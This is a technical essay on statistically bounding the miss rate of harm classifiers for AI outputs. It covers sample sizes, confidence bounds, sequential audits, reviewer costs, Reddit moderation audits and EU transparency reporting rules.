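Labelling errors also matter far more when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the language model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless views as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. If it also correctly labels only 90% of real violations, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. In a harm audit with a clean sample of 30,000, that error would wrongly lower the bound on the miss rate from 10% to 5.3%, making the classifier look better than it is.

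### Why the classifier's own flags cannot supply the base rate

Without an independent base rate, an operator may be tempted to derive one from the classifier's flags. *SCARCE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the rates of rare failures, uses the identity that makes this possible:

base rate = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Reading the flagged outputs gives d, the flagged share times precision. The base rate is d divided by recall, but recall is one minus the miss rate, so the operator has to assume a miss rate to calculate the base rate. In the running example, the 20,000 flags are equally consistent with 90% recall, which gives a base rate of 1.11 per 1,000, and 50% recall, which gives 2 per 1,000.

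Combining such a base rate with a clean audit produces nonsense, because assuming a worse classifier lowers the bound on the miss rate. After a clean sample of 30,000, an operator who assumed 90% recall would calculate a miss rate of at most 9.0%, while one who assumed 50% recall would calculate at most 5.0%. The lower recall gives a larger base rate, which is the denominator. Using only the catches as the base rate also fails, since it assumes that the classifier missed nothing. After a clean sample of 300, the upper bound on the miss rate would then be 998%.

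*SCARCE* takes the classifier's recall from a set of labelled examples and assumes that it stays the same on new data. The calculation is sound if that assumption holds. But users of a deployed AI system may produce kinds of harm that the labelled examples don't include, and recall on those examples wouldn't show that the classifier was missing the new kinds.

Epidemiologists use a more general version, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct the results of an imperfect screening test:

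b = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless items that the test correctly passes. The formula allows for false alarms, but it still needs a value for recall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a severe failure of an automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. Because f is zero, the formula gives a base rate of zero or less, whatever recall one assumes. They conclude that bounding the true rate when a check flags nothing requires independent human data.

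Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the same check had flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on whether recall was 18% or 22% and on a specificity they had to assume. They call this an illustration, partly because they measured recall on recurring patterns of defects, while the formula requires recall on individual conversations.

### When the number of catches is also an estimate

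An operator may not want to pay experts to read all 20,000 flagged outputs. Experts can instead read a random sample to estimate precision. Multiplying that estimate by the flagged share, which is known exactly from the log, gives an estimate of d. If the true precision is lower than the estimate, the classifier caught less harm than estimated and its miss rate is higher. A safe bound on the miss rate therefore combines an upper bound on elusion with a *lower* bound on precision.

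If both bounds are 95% bounds, each has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be nearly 10%, and confidence in the result could fall to almost 90%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% between them. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong can't exceed 5%.

Suppose experts read 400 flagged outputs and judge 200 to be harmful, and find nothing in 30,000 passed outputs. At 97.5% confidence:

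- precision is at least 45.0%, so d is at least 0.0900%
- elusion is at most 3.69/30,000, or 0.0123%

The formula then gives a miss rate of at most 12.0%, compared with 9.1% when d was exact.

The operator can split the 5% risk of error unevenly between precision and elusion. Half of the flagged outputs are harmful, so a small sample gives a fairly good estimate of precision, and raising the confidence level loosens that bound only slightly. If the operator allows a 1% risk of error on precision and 4% on elusion, precision is at least 44.1% and elusion at most 3.22/30,000, and the bound on the miss rate falls to 10.8%. The operator must choose the split before seeing the results, for the same reason it must choose between one-sided and two-sided bounds in advance.

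Reading about 6,500 more passed outputs would lower the bound from 10.8% to 9.1%, as would reading the other 19,600 flagged outputs, so reading those flags for this purpose alone would be wasteful. Webber reaches a similar conclusion for document searches. With 5,000 reviews to divide, assigning about 20% to retrieved documents and 80% to unretrieved ones gave close to the narrowest intervals for recall in a range of cases, although it left precision less certain. The operator may have other reasons to read every flag, such as deciding what to do about the users involved.

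Dividing the risk of error is cautious because it allows for the worst case in both samples at once. Webber recommends simulation instead. The method starts with a prior for the number of relevant documents in each group and updates it with that group's sample. It then draws 40,000 pairs of values from the updated distributions, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. In simulated searches of large collections with few relevant documents, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average. Intervals based on the normal distribution, which the organisers of a major evaluation of legal search had used, contained it only 86% of the time. In one case from that evaluation, the normal interval for recall extended to an impossible 107%, and after a clean sample the interval is exactly 100%, with no margin for error.

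For the operator's two samples, Webber's method would give an upper limit on the miss rate of just under 8%. Most of the improvement on 10.8% comes from the prior, which favours rates close to zero. The method also aims for 95% coverage on average, and Webber notes that guaranteed coverage requires an exact method. If elusion were just above the level corresponding to the 8% limit, about one sample in twelve would still contain no harmful outputs. Dividing the risk of error therefore seems the better choice for a published claim about a harm classifier.

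### Two examples from document review

Ahmadia and colleagues calculate recall twice, each time dividing by an estimated total. The simpler example is the million-document collection with an elusion of 5% and a recall of 55%. In that example, f is 10% and d is 5.5%, and missed documents make up 5% × 90% = 4.5% of the collection. The miss rate is 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 5.5) = 45%, which matches their recall of 55%.

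They treat precision, elusion and the total of 100,000 relevant documents as exact, although the first two come from samples in their scenario. Given the number of documents selected, any two of these figures determine the third. They suggest using this as a check, since the 55,000 relevant documents found and the 45,000 missed should add up to roughly the estimated total. When they don't, recall depends on which figures one trusts. If the sample of discarded documents had put elusion at 6%, the software would have missed 54,000 relevant documents, for a total of 109,000 and a recall of 50%. With the original total, recall would be 55% if calculated from the documents found and 46% if calculated from those missed.

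In their other example, they estimate from an initial random sample that about 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are relevant. The software flags 8,500. Reviewers then sample 1,500 of the remaining 491,500 and find 10 relevant documents, so elusion is 0.67%, with a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 1.2%. This implies about 3,290 missed documents (range 1,720 to 5,900). Dividing by 10,000 gives a miss rate of 33% and a recall of 67% (range about 41% to 83%).

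The range is wide even though it leaves out the uncertainty in the 10,000. Ahmadia and colleagues call that figure a "known richness estimate" (richness is the lawyers' word for the base rate), but it also came from a sample. They also don't use the precision of the 8,500 flagged documents. Their range for recall implies that between 4,100 and 8,280 of these are relevant, a precision of 48% to 97%, which reviewers could easily have narrowed.

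If reviewers had read all 8,500 and confirmed 6,710 as relevant, the number the 67% estimate implies, recall would be between 53% and 80%. The same sample of discarded documents would then give a range of about 26 percentage points instead of 42. When the number found is fixed, each additional missed document also adds to the total number of relevant documents, so recall falls more slowly as misses rise.

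Allowing for error in the estimate of 10,000 relevant documents instead widens the recall range. Suppose the initial sample had 1,500 documents, of which 30 were relevant. The 95% interval for the collection would be about 6,800 to 14,200 relevant documents. If there were only 6,800 and the software missed 5,900, recall would be about 13%, the lower end of the range. The upper end would stay at about 83%, because the software can't have found more than the 8,500 documents it flagged. The range would have a joint confidence of only 90%, since it combines two 95% intervals.

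## Choosing a sample size and counting its cost

In the running example, the smallest sample that can bound the miss rate at 10% is 27,000 outputs, and it does so only if none of them is harmful. An operator who chooses this minimum to save money risks missing the 10% target, because even good classifiers let some harm through, and a single harmful output in the sample raises the bound to about 15%.

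### How often a good classifier fails

Suppose the classifier misses only 1% of harmful outputs, a tenth of what the target allows. About 101 harmful outputs then get past it during the month, and a sample of 27,000 contains 0.27 of them on average. The sample contains none about 76% of the time, so the classifier fails nearly one audit in four. If elusion is half the permitted level, which corresponds to a miss rate of 5.3%, the classifier passes only 22% of audits.

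These figures follow from one formula. At exactly the permitted elusion, the chance of a clean audit is 5%, because that is how the operator chose n. If the true elusion is r times the permitted level, the chance is very nearly

0.05^r

For r = 0.5, the chance of passing is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. The formula contains neither the base rate nor the target, so every minimum-size audit will usually fail a classifier with half the allowed elusion. To pass 90% of the time, a classifier needs an elusion of about 1/28 of the limit. With a 10% target miss rate, that means missing only about 0.4% of harm.

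Lawyers have run into the same problem. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), Dimm examined a test that accepts a document search only if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. He chose the sample size so that a search with recall below 70% would pass at most 2.5% of the time. Dimm called this test useless because a search needed recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. He also pointed out that a reviewer can turn a failure into a pass by judging one borderline document irrelevant.

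### Plans that allow findings

Factory inspectors have long handled this by allowing a few defects in a larger sample. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the handbook of the US standards agency NIST, describes such a plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the largest acceptable number of defects c. It distinguishes the producer's risk, the chance that a good batch fails, from the consumer's risk, the chance that a bad batch passes. A test that allows no defects controls only the consumer's risk.

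Controlling both risks takes two conditions, which NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* sets out as a pair of equations. For a harm audit they could be:

- at the permitted elusion, the chance of c or fewer findings is at most 5%
- at half the permitted elusion, the chance of c or fewer findings is at least 90%

No simple formula gives n and c, but the operator can find them by trial and error. For each c, the first condition fixes the numerator of the upper bound, and the operator raises c until the second condition also holds. With 16 findings allowed, the numerator is 24.3, and a classifier at half the limit passes about 89% of the time. With 17 allowed, the numerator is 25.5, and that classifier passes just over 90% of the time. The sample size is therefore 25.5 divided by the permitted elusion, or about 229,000 outputs. A sample of that size would contain an average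 of 25.5 findings for a classifier at the limit and about 12.8 for one at half the limit.

The table gives the plan for classifiers at other distances from the 10% limit. The third column shows how each classifier would do in the minimum audit.

| True elusion ÷ permitted elusion | True miss rate | Chance that 27,000 reviews are clean | Findings allowed | Numerator | Reviews for a 90% chance of passing |
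|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.1% | 74% | 1 | 4.74 | 43,000 |
| 1/5 | 2.2% | 55% | 3 | 7.75 | 70,000 |
| 1/3 | 3.6% | 37% | 7 | 13.15 | 118,000 |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 22% | 17 | 25.50 | 229,000 |
| 2/3 | 6.9% | 13% | 51 | 64.4 | 578,000 |

An excellent classifier needs only about 60% more reviews than the minimum, but an adequate one can need twenty times as many. Levine (2014), in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, gives a small example of the first case. A sample of 29 with no errors is enough to rule out a 10% error rate in a batch of 2,000 reviewed documents, but a reviewer with an acceptable 1% error rate would fail this test a quarter of the time. Allowing up to two errors in a sample of 61 reduces that risk to 5%.

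An operator therefore needs a rough estimate of how good its classifier is before it chooses n. The estimate can even be biased, since an error in it changes the chance of passing but not the validity of the bound. Once the sample is complete, c needs no separate decision, because it is the largest number of findings for which the upper bound on the miss rate stays within 10%.

The auditor must also choose how much risk to accept of failing a good classifier and of passing a bad one. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, industry usually accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. The plans above reverse those figures. That seems right for harm, because failing a good classifier mostly burdens the operator, who can pay for more reviews, whereas passing a bad one exposes the public to harm.

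### Why 385 and 2,399 do not suit rare harm

People who come to harm audits from document review may bring two sample sizes with them. Both numbers come from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within a margin E at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The true percentage p is unknown, so the convention is to use 50%, which gives the largest n. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 385 documents, and a margin of 2 points requires 2,401, or 2,399 if the collection contains two to three million documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers. One rule they tested stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found.

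A margin of 2 points, which is reasonable for an opinion poll, is about 180 times the permitted elusion of 0.011% in the running example. Levine shows that a fixed margin can produce impossible negative rates when the measured rate is near zero. If 3 of 385 documents (0.78%) are relevant, a margin of 5 points gives a range from −4.22% to 5.78%, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.17% to 2.32%.

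The exact method gives valid but weak bounds at these sample sizes. In the running example, 2,399 clean reviews bound the miss rate at 55%, and 385 bound it at 89%. If a classifier missed half of all harm, auditors reviewing 385 outputs would still find no harm about two times in three.

A sample size of 385 is appropriate for measuring recall if it counts only *relevant* documents, like the 400 in Darrell's rule of thumb. Levine cites a lawsuit over the diabetes drug Actos in which the parties agreed to keep enlarging a random sample until it contained at least 385 relevant documents. Some lawyers instead drew two samples of 385 documents of any kind and divided one estimate by the other. Dimm reports a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which this method's recall estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more when 1% of the documents were relevant.

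### Repeating an audit until it is clean

An operator whose classifier fails an audit may want to draw another sample, especially since good classifiers fail so often. If the operator then reports only the clean audit, the 95% confidence no longer holds. A classifier exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean audit each time, so the chance that at least one of five fresh audits is clean is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With fourteen audits, the chance is about 51%.

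Revising the classifier between audits, as Roitblat's test prescribes, doesn't remove the problem. If the revisions don't improve the classifier, the operator has only given it several chances to pass. If they do, the final classifier may well be good, but the chance of passing a bad one along the way still exceeds 5%.

Throwing away the failed audits also wastes evidence. Suppose an operator plans five audits of the same classifier and finds one harmful output in each of the first four and none in the fifth. Pooling all five gives 4 findings in 135,000 reviews, which bounds the miss rate at 6.3%, while the fifth audit alone gives a bound of only 10%. The pooled bound is valid because the operator decided on five audits beforehand, and stopping at the first clean audit would bias it.

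Lewis and colleagues analysed a subtler version, in which lawyers draw one random sample and keep checking it as their search proceeds. They stop as soon as the search has found the target share of the sample's relevant documents. The estimate fluctuates around the true recall, so the lawyers are more likely to stop when it is too high. In the simplest case, every document is relevant, the target is 50% and the sample contains ten documents. The lawyers stop on finding the fifth, when their recall averages about 45%. Lewis and colleagues found the same bias when lawyers resume the search whenever a sample of discarded documents contains something relevant.

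To fix this, they decide in advance how many of the sample's relevant documents the search must find, and set that number high enough to allow for chance. For 80% recall at 95% confidence, the search must find all 14 relevant documents in a sample that contains 14, 45 of 50, or 380 of 457. Larger samples take more work to collect but let the search stop earlier. For one topic in their experiments, the highest total review effort in 100 trials was 14 times as high with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

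Lewis and colleagues note that the method also works for choosing a cutoff in a classifier's ranking. An operator could collect 50 harmful outputs by random sampling and lower the cutoff until the classifier flags 45 of them. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, finding those 50 would take about 50,000 reviews. A small sample would push the cutoff lower than necessary and cause more false alarms.

Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, propose a simpler procedure. Developers can train, test and adjust a classifier however they like, but they must commit to a final version before they choose a sample size and draw a fresh random sample, which they use only once. Their earlier work can't invalidate the final test, though it can affect their chance of passing.

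### Stopping early without cheating

Auditing 229,000 outputs is wasteful if the first 60,000 are enough to reach a decision. Factories use inspection plans with two or more stages. A very good or very bad first sample ends the inspection, and anything in between leads to another sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 items with a plan that takes up to two samples of 88 items each. The two-stage plan has nearly the same risks but needs fewer inspections on average.

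Dimm designed a five-stage version for document searches with a recall standard of about 75%. Reviewers sample from the whole collection until they have 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it found at least 24 of these and reject it if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50 relevant documents, then 100, 200 and finally 400. They need 34 relevant documents on average if the true recall is 95%, and 272 if it is 75%, the borderline. Dimm set the accept and reject limits for all the stages together so that a search with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing at any stage.

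More recent statistical methods let auditors check the result after every output, which ordinary methods do not reliably allow. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a conventional test will eventually reject a true hypothesis. An operator who updated the ordinary bound after each review would eventually pass a classifier even if its miss rate were exactly at the limit.

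Zhou and colleagues instead treat an audit as a series of bets. They apply the idea to auditors who search for an AI system's weak spots, but its simplest form, a running likelihood ratio, also works for a random sample of passed outputs. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that elusion is at the limit. After each review, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that result if elusion were half the limit, divided by its probability if elusion were at the limit. A harmless output raises the stake very slightly, and a harmful one halves it. If elusion is at or above the limit, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can stop and pass the classifier as soon as the stake reaches 20.

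In the running example, a run with no findings reaches 20 after about 54,000 reviews, twice the minimum for a single test. Each harmful output found adds about 12,500 reviews. A classifier that misses 1% of harm passes after about 62,000 reviews on average, and one with half the permitted elusion passes after about 175,000. Both will pass eventually if the auditors keep going. Nobody can know the total number of reviews in advance, but an operator can set a maximum and stop without a pass on reaching it.

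### Reviewer hours and pay

At five minutes per output, 27,000 reviews take 2,250 hours. An operator would need 14 people working full time to finish within a month. The plan that allows 17 findings takes about 19,100 hours, which would require roughly 120 people to finish in the same time.

Five minutes is an assumption, and review speed varies widely with the material. *Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012), a RAND study of litigation costs, gives about 100 documents an hour as the most ambitious claim for unassisted review. At that rate a reviewer has 36 seconds per document, in which a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words with half the usual comprehension. Nicholas Cole, in an account published by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a team that hoped to review 50 to 60 documents an hour but managed fewer than 30. A long chatbot conversation about chemistry could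 easily take 15 minutes.

| Outputs reviewed per hour | Hours for 3,000 | Hours for 27,000 | Hours for 229,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (36 seconds each) | 30 | 270 | 2,290 |
| 50 (72 seconds) | 60 | 540 | 4,580 |
| 30 (2 minutes) | 100 | 900 | 7,630 |
| 12 (5 minutes) | 250 | 2,250 | 19,100 |
| 4 (15 minutes) | 750 | 6,750 | 57,300 |

Having two people read each output independently doubles the hours, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Reading all 20,000 flagged outputs at five minutes each adds 1,670 hours. Reading a sample of 400 of them instead adds only 33 hours but gives a somewhat looser bound.

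Reviewers' hourly pay depends on the expertise needed to recognise the harm. In ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, a survey from winter 2026, 77.4% of respondents put the price of on-site document review at $25 or more an hour, with many above $40. At $40, the 2,250 hours cost $90,000 and the 19,100 hours about $760,000. Bagdouri and colleagues assumed in 2013 that a lawsuit might need attorneys who bill $400 to $800 an hour. At those rates, the smaller audit costs $0.9 million to $1.8 million and the larger one $7.6 million to $15.3 million. Rates for specialists in biological weapons or child protection differ, but are more likely to resemble those for attorneys than those for on-site document review.

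Setting separate targets for different kinds of harm increases the reviewing time further. Suppose the 10,000 catches divide equally among ten kinds, and the operator wants to bound the miss rate for each at 10%. The caught-harm rate for each kind is 1 in 10,000, so each bound needs about 270,000 clean reviews. If every reviewer can recognise all ten kinds, one sample is enough, and reviewing it at five minutes per output takes 22,500 hours. If each kind needs its own specialist to read the whole sample, the total is 2.7 million readings, or 225,000 hours. If the operator also wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds are correct at once, it can allow each a 0.5% risk of error, and the sample grows to about 476,000.

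Stratified sampling can reduce the number of reviews, and language models can make each one cheaper, though both need care.

### When a looser bound is enough

A looser bound than 10% is enough for many decisions. An operator who only wants to know whether a classifier is badly broken can test whether it misses more than half of all harm. This requires 3,000 reviews that find no harm, which take 250 hours at five minutes each. A good classifier is also more likely to pass this test than one for a 10% bound. An audit of 3,000 outputs finds no harm about 97% of the time if the classifier misses 1% of harm, and about 72% of the time if it misses 10%.

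Going from a 50% bound to a 10% bound takes another 24,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours. The extra reviews are worthwhile if the operator would act differently on the two results, for example by launching a product at 10% but not at 50%. If it would launch either way, its reviewers could do more good by reading outputs that scored just below the threshold and using the misses to improve the classifier. For mild harms, the number of harmful outputs that reach users may matter more than the miss rate. Three thousand reviews that find no harmful outputs are already enough to show that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed outputs are harmful, which may be tolerable for rude language.

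The choice of sample size also depends on what happens if the audit fails. Bagdouri and colleagues point out that missing an agreed target in a lawsuit, even narrowly, can lead to expensive remedial work. An operator in a similar position, perhaps with a regulator or a customer waiting for the result, has good reason to choose a larger audit that can still pass with some findings. If failing only means that the operator takes a closer look, a small audit is enough, and an occasional false alarm matters little.

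For the rarest harms, no affordable random sample gives even a moderately useful bound. For weapons instructions that the classifier catches once per 100,000 outputs, even bounding the miss rate at 50% takes 300,000 reviews that find no misses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether people still understand research done by AI, recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit when failures are rare, while still choosing a portion at random so that auditors can follow trends. An operator looking for weapons instructions could likewise search for suspicious conversations and keep a modest random sample as a check for large failures. The search may find misses that the random sample would almost certainly not contain, but a search that finds none would not bound the miss rate.

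## Recall audits of comment moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't say how platforms should measure the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, or on what content. A platform could pick whichever figure looks best, so Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall. A platform with low precision removes lawful speech, and one with low recall leaves up much of the content it is supposed to remove. Most of the study examines how much work it takes to estimate recall, first in a simulation and then on Reddit.

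### A keyword filter with 95% accuracy

The simulation used Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments, each rated for toxicity by at least ten people. Wei and colleagues could therefore hide the ratings of all but the sampled comments and compare the resulting estimate with the true value. Of about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% were toxic.

A simple filter built from ten words that predict toxicity stood in for a moderation system. It removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic, and missed about 67,000 other toxic comments. Its recall was 33%, but its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for a filter that removed nothing.

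Elusion, which Wei and colleagues call the false negative rate, was 4.1%. Estimating it to within 20% (about 3.3% to 4.9%) required a random sample of 2,247 comments. Given the known number of harmful comments caught, that range puts recall between 29% and 38%.

### Why estimating a rate costs more than bounding it

To estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value at 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

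n = 96 × (1 − p) / p

labels. The 96 is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², and for a rare harm it is also roughly the number of harmful items the sample must contain. A count of rare events typically varies by about its square root, so a count that averages 96 varies by about 10, and a 95% margin is twice that, or 20% of 96. Bounding a rate with a clean sample takes only enough labels for three harmful items on average at that rate.

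The table combines figures from Wei and colleagues with estimates in the last row from *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021). It also includes the clean sample for comparison.

| Rate | Labels to estimate it within 20% | Within 10% | Clean labels to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 3,500 | 29 |
| 5.9% | 1,500 | 6,100 | 50 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 38,000 | 299 |
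| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 3.8 million | 30,000 |

The estimate takes about 30 times as much auditing but always gives a usable answer, whereas a clean sample is likely only if the true rate is well below the limit.

Estimating elusion also takes more labels when the classifier is better, because misses are rarer. In the 10-million-output example, estimating elusion to within 20% takes about 800,000 labels if the classifier misses 10% of harm and almost 5 million if it misses 1%. In both cases, a sample with no misses must include at least 27,000 outputs to establish a 10% bound.

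A good classifier's elusion doesn't need to be known so precisely, though. A 20% error in elusion moved the keyword filter's recall by four or five percentage points, but it would move the recall of a classifier that catches 90% of harm by only about two, to 88% or 92%. McGrath and Burke consider any margin from 10% to 50% of the rate reasonable. At 50%, the operator would need about 136,000 labels, still five times the minimum for a clean audit, and could place recall between 86% and 95%.

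### The Reddit audit

Wei and colleagues then audited six Reddit communities for personal attacks, using comments from December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 visible comments per community and scored them with a language model trained to recognise personal attacks. They sorted each community's comments by score into eight equal bins and had an annotator label 50 random comments from each bin, 400 per community. At 600 comments an hour, labelling all 2,400 comments would have taken about four hours.

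| Community | Attacks among 400 labels | Estimated share of visible comments | Comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 28 | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 19 | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 17 | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 16 | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 12 | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 6 | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% |

(The counts in the second column follow from the published shares, since every bin had the same size and the same number of labels.)

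These recall figures are estimates of an upper limit, because Wei and colleagues had incomplete records of the removed comments and assumed that every removal was a correctly identified personal attack. The assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only a fifth of its removals were personal attacks, its recall would be about 50% instead of 84%. The records also don't separate automated removals from those made by human moderators, so the audit measures each community's moderation as a whole rather than a classifier's recall.

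The published confidence intervals look much too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75% for the share of visible comments that are attacks, a relative margin of 17%. This estimate rests on six attacks in 400 labels, but the paper also calculates that even a 20% margin would take about 5,000 labels there with the best allocation among the bins. If the labels are treated as a simple random sample, which is slightly cautious, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.55% to 3.2%. Recall would then be between 70% and 93%, rather than the paper's 81% to 86%. For r/politics, the same correction widens the recall interval from 9%–11% to 7%–14%. Recall is still clearly higher for r/legaladvice than for r/politics, but 400 labels give a less precise estimate for each community than the paper suggests.

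By the paper's calculation, estimates with a 20% margin of error would require between 1,401 random labels for r/politics and 7,591 for r/legaladvice. Samples of this size are enough because personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments, so a few thousand comments contain about a hundred attacks. If a harm occurs in only 1 in 10,000 passed outputs, a sample of 5,000 would contain no examples about 60% of the time.

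### Do recall intervals hold their stated confidence?

A correctly calculated interval can still be unreliable, because the usual formula assumes that estimates follow a normal distribution, and they don't when a sample contains few positives. McGrath and Burke calculated how often the standard normal interval contains the true rate in a sample of 600, which gives a margin of 4 percentage points under the conventional assumption of a 50% rate. At a true rate of 10%, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time. This falls to 45% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 6% at 1 in 10,000, because most samples at those rates contain no positives, and the interval then contains only zero.

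Recall is also complicated to estimate because it is a ratio of two estimated quantities. Webber tested nine kinds of recall interval in simulated document searches. For each type of collection, he created 1,000 searches with known recall, drew 1,000 samples from each, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. The share of relevant documents ranged from 2% to 80% in the "neutral" collections and from 0.3% to 11.5% in the "legal" ones, which were modelled on a real evaluation of legal search.

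| Method for a 95% interval | Coverage, neutral | Coverage, legal |
|---|---|---|
| Treat recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% |
| Normal, adding 1 to each count | 95% | 90% |
| Normal, adding 2 to each count | 95% | 83% |
| Beta-binomial (the simulation method Webber recommends) | 95% | 95% |

The normal approximation seems acceptable until relevant documents become rare. Adding a small number to each count is a standard correction for simple proportions, but here adding 2 gave worse coverage than adding nothing. In a large collection, adding two relevant documents to the unretrieved sample scales up to thousands of misses that don't exist, which makes the recall estimate far too low.

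The estimates were also biased. In Webber's example of a search with 25% recall, checked with a sample of 100 retrieved documents and 100 unretrieved ones, the recall estimate averaged 31%. Samples with few misses raise the estimate by more than samples with many misses lower it.

Intervals that contain the true value as often as they claim to tend to be wider. In the legal collections, the beta-binomial intervals were 28 percentage points wide on average, and the normal ones were 23. One team in the 2009 evaluation had an estimated recall of 86.5%, with a normal interval of 83% to 90% and a beta-binomial interval of 62% to 88%.

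Webber's rarest topics still made up 0.3% of a collection, so these results don't show how well the beta-binomial method works for harm as rare as 1 in 10,000.

### What stratifying by score saves

Sorting comments into bins by a classifier's score, as in the Reddit audit, is a form of stratified sampling. Auditors estimate the rate in each bin and average the results, weighting each bin by its share of the comments. Because people label every sampled comment, a poor classifier can't bias the estimate, but auditors need more labels to reach the same precision than they would with a good one.

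Sampling some bins more heavily than others reduces the number of labels needed. If almost no comments in a bin are violations, a few labels are enough to establish that, and the rest can go to bins that mix violations and harmless comments. The best allocation gives each bin labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Auditors don't know the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues estimate them from a pilot sample of 50 labels per bin.

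In the Civil Comments simulation, this reduced the number of labels needed for a 20% margin from 2,247 to about 940 (58%). Drawing the bins and allocating the sample with perfect knowledge of the labels would have reduced it to 353. On Reddit, the estimated reductions ranged from 15% for r/wow to 42% for r/pcmasterrace, although the scoring model was trained on a different community.

When violations are very rare, the pilot sample usually contains none, which leaves auditors no basis for favouring any bin. If 1 comment in 10,000 is a violation, a pilot of 400 labels spread over eight equal bins contains none about 96% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that larger pilots helped when violations were rarer, but dividing the comments into more bins did not, because each bin then had fewer pilot labels. Even if the 42% saving held at 1 in 10,000, auditors would still need about 560,000 labels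 for a 20% margin.

Pinterest's score-weighted sampling avoids this problem. Dobi and colleagues recommend adjusting how strongly the score affects selection so that the sample contains as many violations as possible while keeping its effective size large enough. In their simulations, sampling high scores too heavily made the estimates much less precise, because a low-scoring violation was then unlikely to enter the sample but carried a very large weight if it did.

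When an audit finds no harm, stratifying the sample doesn't lower the bound unless auditors add an assumption. Suppose they read 15,000 outputs from the highest-scoring tenth of passed outputs and 15,000 from the rest, and find no harm. All the missed harm could be in the lower-scoring nine tenths, where the bound is 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. The bound for all passed outputs is nine tenths of that, about 1 in 5,600, whereas a simple random sample of 30,000 gives 1 in 10,000. Sampling each part in proportion to its size also gives 1 in 10,000.

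If the auditors could assume that low-scoring outputs are harmful at most a tenth as often as high-scoring ones, the bound would fall to about 1 in 29,000. But a clean audit can't test that assumption, and the assumption would fail for any kind of harm the scoring model doesn't recognise.

### What platforms now report

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes part of what Wei and colleagues wanted. Since July 2025, it has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately. It also lists the miss rate and the "false omission rate", another name for elusion, among the indicators platforms may describe. It requires recall "for automatically removed content", an odd phrase because recall depends on the content that a platform didn't remove.

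*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first reports under these rules from eight large platforms. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, to the nearest hundredth of a percent, and 52% recall. For users' content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. Instagram reported 73% recall, and the other five reported between 87% and 99%.

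These figures can't be used to rank the platforms. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the rules still don't specify what data platforms should use to calculate "accuracy". Platforms must describe their method, but one may label a random sample while another counts how many removals users successfully appealed. Under the second method, a platform could improve its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

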